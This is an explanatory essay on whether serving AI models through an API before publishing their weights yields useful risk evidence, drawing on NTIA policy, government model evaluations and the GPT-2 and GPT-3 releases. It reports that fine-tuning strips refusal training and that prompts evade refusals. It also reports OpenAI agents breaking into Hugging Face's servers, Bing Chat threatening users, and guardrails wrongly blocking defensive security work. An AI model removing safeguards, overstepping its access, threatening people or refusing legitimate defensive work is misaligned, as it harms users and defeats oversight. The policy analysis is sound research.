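# Serving an AI model through an API before publishing its weights: does the delay produce useful evidence?

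## What is a closed deployment window, and what is it for?

A closed deployment window is the period in which people can use an AI model only through its provider's servers, before the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Some developers fix the publication date in advance, and others use the window to decide whether to publish at all. The idea goes back to 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in instalments and watched for misuse between them. More recently, the French company Mistral AI opened Mistral Large 4 to customers over the internet on 6 October 2026 and released it for download on 29 October, as the Austrian site news.at reported in *Mistral Large 4*.

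Closed deployment windows are relevant to a wider dispute about how to govern downloadable models. One position is that governments should monitor for harm and restrict publication only when evidence calls for it. A window seems a natural source of that evidence, since the developer can watch real people use the model while it can still withhold the weights. How useful the evidence is depends partly on what a provider can see and do before publication, and on what it loses afterwards.

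### Weights, and what publication changes

A trained model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without going through its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples to change its behaviour. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model.

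The alternative is to serve the model through an application programming interface, or API. The weights stay on the provider's servers, which receive requests from users' programs and send back answers. Because every request passes through these servers, the provider can keep logs, filter requests and answers, limit heavy users and close accounts. It can also change the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not take those copies back.

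Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses almost all ability to recall them. It can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

Publishing the weights also ends most monitoring. The developer can't see how people use a model on their own machines. Many people instead rent capacity from companies that host models, and these companies may know which model they are serving. Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with such hosts. Hardware also limits who can run the largest models privately. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 before servers. Renting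 avoids that outlay, so the hardware cost probably deters casual misusers more than organised ones.

Safeguards, the measures that block harmful use, can be avoided or removed once a model's weights are published. Filters and account checks are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the model can run it without them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also reviewed defences against such fine-tuning and found that, when other researchers attacked them, the best held for only several hundred steps of hostile training. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to get past its defences.

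An API gives the provider an opportunity to notice misuse and respond to it until the weights are published, but it is not safe in itself. Users can get around a closed model's refusals with carefully worded prompts, and the provider may misread what it sees. For example, a request to find security flaws in a program could come from an attacker or from its maintainers, and the wording may be identical.

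### The steps between closed and open

Developers have options between keeping a model private and publishing its weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one whose components are all public. A shorter list is enough for a developer considering open weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an essay by Thinking Machines, an American AI company with its own fine-tuning service, describes a path that starts with limited access, moves to monitored general access and then hosted fine-tuning, and ends with publication.

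A provider gives up the least control when it gives access only to a few vetted users, because it knows who they are and can cut any of them off. It can't be completely sure who is using the model, though, since users can share credentials or a screen. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences.

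Under monitored general access, the provider no longer chooses its users. It has to infer their intentions from their requests, across many more accounts, and some users will test the filters on purpose. But it can still tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

A provider that offers fine-tuning gives up some control over the model's behaviour. Users send in their own training data, the provider's servers adjust a copy of the model, and the adjusted copy stays on those servers. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, since a user can train away refusals. The provider can still monitor use, keep its outer filters running and revoke access. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer using the service as a rehearsal for publishing the weights will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see the misuse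 that would occur with open weights. The developer must therefore be ready to tolerate or intercept more real harm as the rehearsal becomes more realistic.

Full publication gives up whatever control the developer still has. Some developers have tried a halfway version, letting only approved applicants download the weights. Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical control because researchers share files within their circles. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023 showed how hard such restrictions are to enforce. In terms of control, a gated download is much closer to publication than to an API.

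A developer can also lose its window by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterward, but according to Solaiman, they leaked 12 days later. A plan to observe a model before releasing its weights therefore depends on secure servers as well as good observation.

### Why information is worth more before publication

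The argument for a closed deployment window needs only the premise that nobody can undo publication. A developer that waits can still publish later. Suppose a developer discovers, three weeks after people start using its model, that the model is unexpectedly helpful to a certain kind of criminal. If the model is still available only through an API, the developer can block those requests, close the accounts and withhold the weights. If it published the weights on the first day, it can warn people and do better with its next model, which helps, but considerably less.

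This is the ordinary argument for keeping an option open. It is sound, but it does not establish that a window will produce any information, or that the information will arrive in time. Solaiman thought that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months and sometimes years, whereas Mistral's window lasted 23 days. The argument also assumes that the developer would act on bad news. If it would publish on the planned day whatever it found, the findings would not affect publication, although they may still help others prepare. Waiting also keeps people from putting the weights to good use in the meantime.

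A single case of misuse cannot settle whether to publish a model's weights, because any capable model can contribute to some harm. The usual test is marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds almost no risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

The answer depends heavily on what the open release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues note that the baseline can be the status quo or a more restricted release of the same model through an API. The second baseline suits a window particularly well, because it isolates what publication would add to the access people already have. Using it also requires assessing how well the API's own safeguards work. When Thinking Machines decided to publish its Inkling models in 2026, it compared them with the open-weight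 models already available and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. That baseline is reasonable for a model behind the frontier, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial ones. If every developer compares its model with the last one published, each release in a long series could pass the test while the total risk climbs.

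### Three purposes that developers tend to mix

Developers use closed deployment windows to learn about misuse, to give defenders time, and to earn money or finish the product. One window can serve all of these purposes, so people easily confuse them, but each has different requirements.

To learn about misuse, a provider needs a varied population of users and has to examine what they do. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that nobody can predict all the ways people will abuse a model. Its main example was a joint operation with Microsoft against state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With open weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. More recently, Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the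 development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes that discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system. Both cases show that API monitoring can catch serious misuse, but not how much it misses.

A closed window can also give defenders time to prepare, even if the developer learns nothing from it. Software maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and others can use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers have unrestricted access to it. Both OpenAI and Thinking Machines compare this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw keeps it quiet for a while so that the vendor can fix it. A few skilled users may be enough, but they need a model that will help them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,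 in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails wrongly classified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack, so it turned to open-weight models instead. Filters strict enough for the general public can therefore block the defensive work that early access is meant to allow.

Companies can have commercial as well as safety reasons for a closed deployment window. When OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in 2020, it said that sales would help pay for its research and that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. There is nothing improper about having both reasons, but a company that earns money from exclusive access has a reason unrelated to safety to prolong the window. A company that wants attention and outside developers has a reason to shorten it.

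Mistral's 23-day window included all of this. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that Mistral planned a public API, where it would monitor access and automatically block malicious requests, and a private API for leading cybersecurity firms and state authorities. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* adds that Mistral charged for use of the public preview, gave its partners a more permissive version, and planned to keep training the model until publication. The continued training complicates what Mistral could learn from the window, because customers were using an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) than the one it meant to publish, which it expected to be better. Blocking malicious requests protects the public during the window, but it also cuts short the conversations that would show how far a malicious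 user could get without the filters.

### How a window differs from laboratory testing

A developer can learn a lot about a model before the public uses it. Before it published Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and skills and gave four outside organisations early access to look for problems. It also trained variants of the models to comply with harmful requests and measured what those variants could do. This is a form of malicious fine-tuning, in which a developer or tester acts as an attacker would to find the worst case.

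Laboratory testing measures what a model can do for someone determined to misuse it, but not whether anyone would try. Testers can switch off every safeguard because no stranger has access. A closed deployment window shows what people actually attempt, usually with the safeguards on. A model may still be dangerous if little misuse appears during the window, because dangerous users may not have turned up yet or may be waiting for the weights.

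Since an attacker with the weights can retrain them, only laboratory testing, not a closed deployment window, can examine the fully altered model before outsiders have it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities for the period before release. Practice lags well behind these priorities. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. For most of these releases, then, there was little suitable laboratory evidence to consider alongside anything a window might have shown.

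## What evidence does a wait-and-see policy on open weights need?

In 2024, when evidence about the risks of open-weight models was also scarce, the US government chose a wait-and-see policy of monitoring the models first and restricting them later if necessary. The reasoning came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA was fairly specific about the evidence such a policy would need, so we can check how much of it the government has since collected.

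### How NTIA came to recommend waiting

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

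NTIA opened a one-month comment period in February 2024 with a Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether API access carries less risk than other forms of access, and whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already spread. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

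NTIA considered three approaches for the government: restrict the availability of weights, monitor the field while building the capacity to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness. Restriction included bans, export controls, licences and mandatory staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually as it evaluates the effects. A legal requirement to begin with a period of closed deployment would therefore have counted as a restriction in NTIA's scheme, even if its purpose was to gather evidence.

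The argument for restricting weights was that it might keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and rival states, but NTIA expected restrictions to have substantial drawbacks. They could slow safety research, make advanced models harder for outsiders to examine, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. Developers elsewhere could keep publishing weights regardless of US policy. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A rule based on model size could also miss some of the harm, since people were already making AI-generated child sexual abuse material with models far smaller than those the order covered.

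Promoting openness would have put the lightest burden on developers, but NTIA thought it would limit the government's ability to understand new risks or prepare for them. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and allow more targeted responses. It would also be expensive, and NTIA warned that a badly run programme could use up money without reducing risk much.

NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It had too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It added that a ban would limit what evidence could be gathered, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about open models by using them. This is a better argument against a ban than against a delay of a few weeks. During a delay, people can still learn a lot from the model through an API, although they can't examine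 its internals, and they eventually get the weights.

The agency also identified a serious weakness in its own approach, because waiting for evidence could mean imposing restrictions too late. Evidence strong enough to justify them might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. Yet NTIA thought restrictions would be most effective before a capability first appeared in an open-weight model, since removing it from circulation afterwards may be impossible.

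### What NTIA wanted the government to watch

NTIA proposed a programme to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act when it crosses them. The government would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk it would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses.

Some of the suggested indicators were technical, such as an AI agent's ability to affect things outside the computer it runs on. Others were social, such as how widely people had adopted a system, or how easily they could buy the materials needed for a weapon. NTIA put particular weight on leading indicators, which give warning of what open-weight models will be able to do later. The best available one was the performance of closed models, so NTIA wanted independent or government audits of some of them.

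It called the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's capability the "policymaking runway". One commenter, the Center for AI Policy, put the gap at around a year and a half in 2024. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios to test.

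Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also conflict. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models and thought the national gap was widening. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. Both compare countries as well as open and closed models, so they don't measure the open-closed lag exactly. Still, a government that needs a year to agree on a rule probably can't count on having enough time if it starts only once a closed model shows the capability.

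NTIA gave a worked example of how evidence could lead to action, using the risk that AI would enable more people to build a weapon. One indicator was how much training a person would need to build it with a model's help, from a doctorate down to no specialised education. The other was how hard the materials were to get. Evaluators would estimate the training needed by consulting specialists and by red-teaming the best open and closed models, which means trying to get dangerous help from them.

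A grid then matched each combination of required skill and access to materials to possible responses. If a person with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the suggested response was for the government to consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials. If the task still required a doctorate and the supplier had to track purchases, the suggested response was to do nothing. If an average adult could do it but the materials were heavily regulated, the only response in the grid was to restrict the models.

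NTIA gave this example as an illustration and left the real thresholds to experts in each risk, but it helps show what kind of information a period of API-only access could add. Neither indicator in the example requires observing ordinary users. But NTIA also wanted information from developers and hosting platforms for its wider monitoring, so records of API use would have had a place in the programme.

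However, the government hardly had a programme to put it in. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and much of NTIA's advice was about building that capacity. Its *Recommendations* pointed to one existing source of evidence, the red-teaming results that developers of certain powerful models were to give the government under Biden's order.

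### What the government built afterwards

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, left developers to decide whether to publish weights and called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also gave CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute, the job of evaluating American and foreign systems for national security risks. The plan was therefore consistent with NTIA's recommendation not to restrict weights and kept some of the testing, but it did not adopt NTIA's system of thresholds and responses.

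CAISI's evaluations are the most substantial part of existing monitoring, but they also had a competitive purpose. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. When CAISI published it, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Such comparisons can help a government estimate the runway, but they don't establish whether a model is safe to publish.

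The early evaluations also came after publication. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its results on 12 December. CAISI tested the model's abilities and counted its downloads. In the model's first month, people downloaded it less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss over the equivalent period. Downloads are one of the social indicators NTIA had in mind, but a download count doesn't show what people do with a model or how many use a copy hosted by someone else.

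The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, which avoided any differences that a company's API might introduce. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws.

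CAISI did not remove the model's refusal training before testing it. It acknowledged that people can remove that training when they have the weights, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The evaluation therefore usefully measured what someone could get by prompting the published model, but it did not measure the worst case.

Kimi K3 was different because the evaluators finished before the weights were due. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and intended to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, UK AISI and the US CAISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.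 The simulation had no active defenders, so these results are evidence about small and weakly defended networks.

The assessment shows that a government can learn something useful in only 11 days, but also that haste and limited access can limit what it learns. The institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. This weakness in the safeguards made the capability test more informative, because refusals didn't obscure what the model could do.

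Monitoring after publication appears to be less developed. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese models, which found that American companies already used open-weight Chinese models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behave. The chairmen were arguing for a tougher policy towards China, so their account of the dangers calls for some caution. Their finding about tracking is more credible, because it follows from the fact that people can run open weights on their own machines.

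CAISI also has little power to act on what it finds. Just Security notes that NIST can issue guidelines but can't make them binding. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate models during procurement. This could affect which models the government uses, but it would not stop a developer from publishing one.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

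Whether this patchy record counts against a wait-and-see policy depends partly on who should bear the burden of proof. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that a "highly committal" policy should respond only to risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Members of Congress made a related argument against SB 1047, a California bill on advanced models, as did Governor Newsom when he vetoed it. This view is attractive because a restriction based on a misunderstood risk can do considerable harm without making anyone safer.

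*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that setting a high standard of evidence can prevent people from ever meeting it. If developers hold most of the information about their models, and the government won't require them to disclose it without strong evidence of harm, the evidence may never come out. The paper's example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on how they arose.

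They also argue that the evidence researchers have is biased. Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and many of the people who measure them are funded or employed by companies that regulation would affect. Harms without precedent are particularly easy to neglect. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth, and the earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Under a policy based only on past incidents, those nine flights would have been reassuring.

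Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that five people who wrote the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. These affiliations are relevant to how much trust the article deserves, but they don't refute it. Some people ask for more evidence because they want delay, and others because they don't know whether a policy would work.

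The circularity objection is harder to answer, and the other side has accepted much of it. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. They suggest that where experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster. Beckwith (2025), summarizing their article in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, adds that standards for credible evidence vary between areas of policy. This matters for rare catastrophes, where demanding many observed cases would be absurd.

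Both groups therefore support rules that reveal more about AI risks. They seem to disagree mainly about how much a government may require before it has that evidence. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that make risks easier to identify and study, and they list 15 objectives for such rules. They do not claim that weak evidence is enough to ban open weights. A compulsory closed window is a hard case for this compromise because it both gathers evidence and temporarily restricts release. A four-week window is a much smaller commitment than a ban, but a year-long window might feel like a ban to a company whose model would be out of date by the end.

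The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to arrive and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. With its programme, NTIA tried to avoid both mistakes by preparing to act before deciding whether to. That approach can work for open weights, but only if governments actually prepare and gather the right kind of evidence.

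### Five tests for the evidence from a window

A closed deployment window could supply part of what NTIA wanted. The history above suggests five tests for the evidence it yields.

1. The evidence arrives before publication. The assessment of Kimi K3 did so with four days to spare. That may be long enough for a developer to postpone a release, but probably not for a government to make a rule or for anyone to investigate an ambiguous result.

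2. It concerns the model as people will use it once it is open. By then it may have lost its filters and refusals, and it may be a later checkpoint. Evidence about a more restricted version can still be informative if it is bad. If the filtered model already gives dangerous help, the unfiltered one almost certainly will too. Good results from the filtered model are much less reassuring.

3. It can register rare harms. Suppose a spacecraft has a one in 25 chance of failing on each flight. It will still complete nine flights in a row about 69% of the time, so nine successes reveal little about whether it is safe enough. With a model, the result depends on how many would-be attackers use it during the window and on detection sensitivity, the share of real misuse attempts that the monitoring recognises. If either is close to zero, the window will be quiet whether or not the model is dangerous.

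4. It reaches those who decide. A developer's monitoring staff may find a problem without having any say over the release date. Governments often depend on what companies choose to tell them, as the Bing Chat case suggests, though a 2026 US order on early government access to models bears on this. The evidence also has to arrive in a form that officials can assess, with enough detail about what the developer looked for and could have missed.

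5. It is tied to an action. The developer or government should name a stop condition in advance, meaning a finding that would halt or postpone publication. Otherwise people who want to publish can decide afterwards that whatever they found was acceptable. NTIA's grid was a rough model of how to avoid this. The assessment of Kimi K3 had no equivalent: the institutes reported that the model would attempt to develop exploits, but they did not specify what result would have justified keeping the weights closed.

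## What did the first windows, for GPT-2 and GPT-3, reveal?

Developers were delaying publishing weights so they could look for misuse several years before governments asked what such a delay should show. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI could observe very different things in the two cases, though people often cite both as evidence that gradual release works.

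### GPT-2 in four instalments

GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. The larger versions wrote coherently more often. OpenAI published the smallest in February 2019 and withheld the three larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

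| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a template for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. It also hoped the delay would give researchers time to prepare for misuse and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

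Four research groups worked with OpenAI in the meantime. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect it. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. OpenAI gave its partners the model itself under a legal agreement, access to it through a secure interface, or both. The agreement required progress reports every four weeks and a copy of any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

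These terms gave OpenAI a lot of control over its own reviewers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that researchers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their discussions to press coverage, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had also seen some talk of spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for carrying them out.

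Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss the most capable attackers. They divided potential attackers into people with little skill, programmers able to build a malicious tool, and highly skilled, well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. The first two groups often organise in public forums. State-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI could hardly observe them and said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

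The partners' experiments produced more definite results. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and asked people whether the result was credible. In one early test, 72% of a group found the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. A person had selected the best samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In a follow-up, a script generated and screened the text without human selection. People rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model at 6.72 and the largest at 6.91.

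OpenAI said that the small gap in credibility between the two largest models made it more inclined to publish the largest. This is a marginal-risk argument, and using OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline made the final step look small. The larger jump in credibility had come with the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had published in August even though it said then that the early Cornell results made it more cautious.

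Detecting the text was difficult. When the models could choose from their full range of words, OpenAI's simple detector correctly classified 88% of samples in an equal mix of web pages and text from the smallest model, but only 74% when the text came from the largest. Guessing would give 50%. When OpenAI restricted each choice to the 40 most likely words, accuracy rose to 93% even for the largest model, so a spammer could make detection harder just by lifting that restriction.

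OpenAI's better detector reached about 95% accuracy for the largest model. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. The difference matters because most text online comes from people. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, a website that received a million human posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

CTEC tested how extremists might misuse GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on four collections of writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. Its researchers had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The results mostly matched the ideology of the source texts, although the white supremacist version once produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to Islam. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the fine-tuned models' text in a small test, but it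 almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. The researchers therefore thought that even a few flagged posts from one network would justify suspicion.

This was an early form of malicious fine-tuning, and it showed a use that OpenAI had not found anyone attempting on the forums. OpenAI published the largest model anyway. In August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but it had not specified which findings or how much misuse would do so.

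### Publishing a smaller model and serving the full one

Each stage of GPT-2's release made a set of weights public irreversibly, so the staged release was not a closed deployment window in the sense used for Mistral Large 4. Because the weights were public, OpenAI had to watch forums rather than usage logs, and it could still control access only to the larger sizes it had not yet released.

The staged release of GPT-2 had one advantage over an API, since people could use the smaller models as they would any open-weight model, including by fine-tuning them without supervision. But OpenAI was learning about a weaker model than the one it had to decide whether to release. An API window provides evidence about the full model, but only with its safeguards on.

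People now use "staged release" for both practices. Solaiman put GPT-2 in the same category as Stable Diffusion, which began as a hosted service. Companies that don't intend to publish weights often use the term to mean only that a few people get to use a model before everyone else. GPT-2 is therefore a fairly weak precedent for the API windows of 2026, even if its release went well.

### How replication reduced the value of waiting

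By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling, published the weights of their own 1.5 billion parameter version. They estimated that the cloud computing for a training run cost about $50,000, and Google provided the computing for their project.

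In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if the model was hard to replicate, and they had shown it wasn't. They also thought large language models were the best available tool for countering generated text, so publication would help defenders. OpenAI had also withheld its training data, so the students assembled a substitute called OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

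Some researchers chose not to publish models they had built. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and intended to release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back the larger versions of GROVER, which could both write and detect fake news. Coordination was therefore possible, but a single group could undo it by publishing, and OpenAI largely could not find out how far other replications had got.

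Once the Brown version was public, withholding OpenAI's own weights protected people much less. OpenAI accepted that it couldn't stop motivated attackers from replicating the model. By November other developers had also released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last two months or so of the delay were probably more useful for demonstrating the process than for preventing harm.

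Replicating models of this size has since become far cheaper. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Andrej Karpathy's software could train the smallest GPT-2 on a single server. This doesn't show that a student could replicate a leading model of 2026, but a developer can't assume its window will last as long as it wants, because the protection ends when someone else publishes a comparable model.

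### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI did not expect

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for launching an API that June instead of publishing the weights. It said the API would raise money, make it easier to respond to misuse, and give smaller organisations access to models like GPT-3, which it considered too large and expensive for most people to run themselves.

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in a private beta. Customers needed approval for each application before it went live, and reviewers asked how risky the application was, how freely its users could generate text and who they would be. OpenAI planned to "broaden access over time" and had ended the waiting list by March 2022, but it never published GPT-3's weights.

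OpenAI had expected influence operations, in which people covertly spread political messages, to be a leading form of misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including generating spam for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

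This is good evidence that observing real users can teach a developer things its own risk analysis missed. But OpenAI had built its detection systems around the misuse it expected and adapted them only after encountering other kinds. It was slower to act where it had no clear policy.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. In a pilot study that allowed longer text, OpenAI found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI could correct the safeguard because GPT-3 was still behind an API.

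These lessons took almost two years to accumulate. The count of "hundreds" is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave neither the number of users it monitored nor an estimate of how many misusers it missed. It openly asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

The API eventually let OpenAI see some of the attackers it couldn't monitor in 2019. OpenAI and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and these hackers belonged to the group that forum monitoring was least likely to reveal. We still can't tell from GPT-3 how well API misuse predicts misuse of open weights. OpenAI never published the model's weights, so nobody can compare what people tried through the API with what they would have done with the weights.

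### Was the caution unnecessary?

In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI suggested that it had been too cautious with GPT-2. The post described the release as an example of treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and linked this caution to the expectation that very powerful AI would arrive in a sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, objected. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each step, and he said many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the company was now implying that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before slowing a release.

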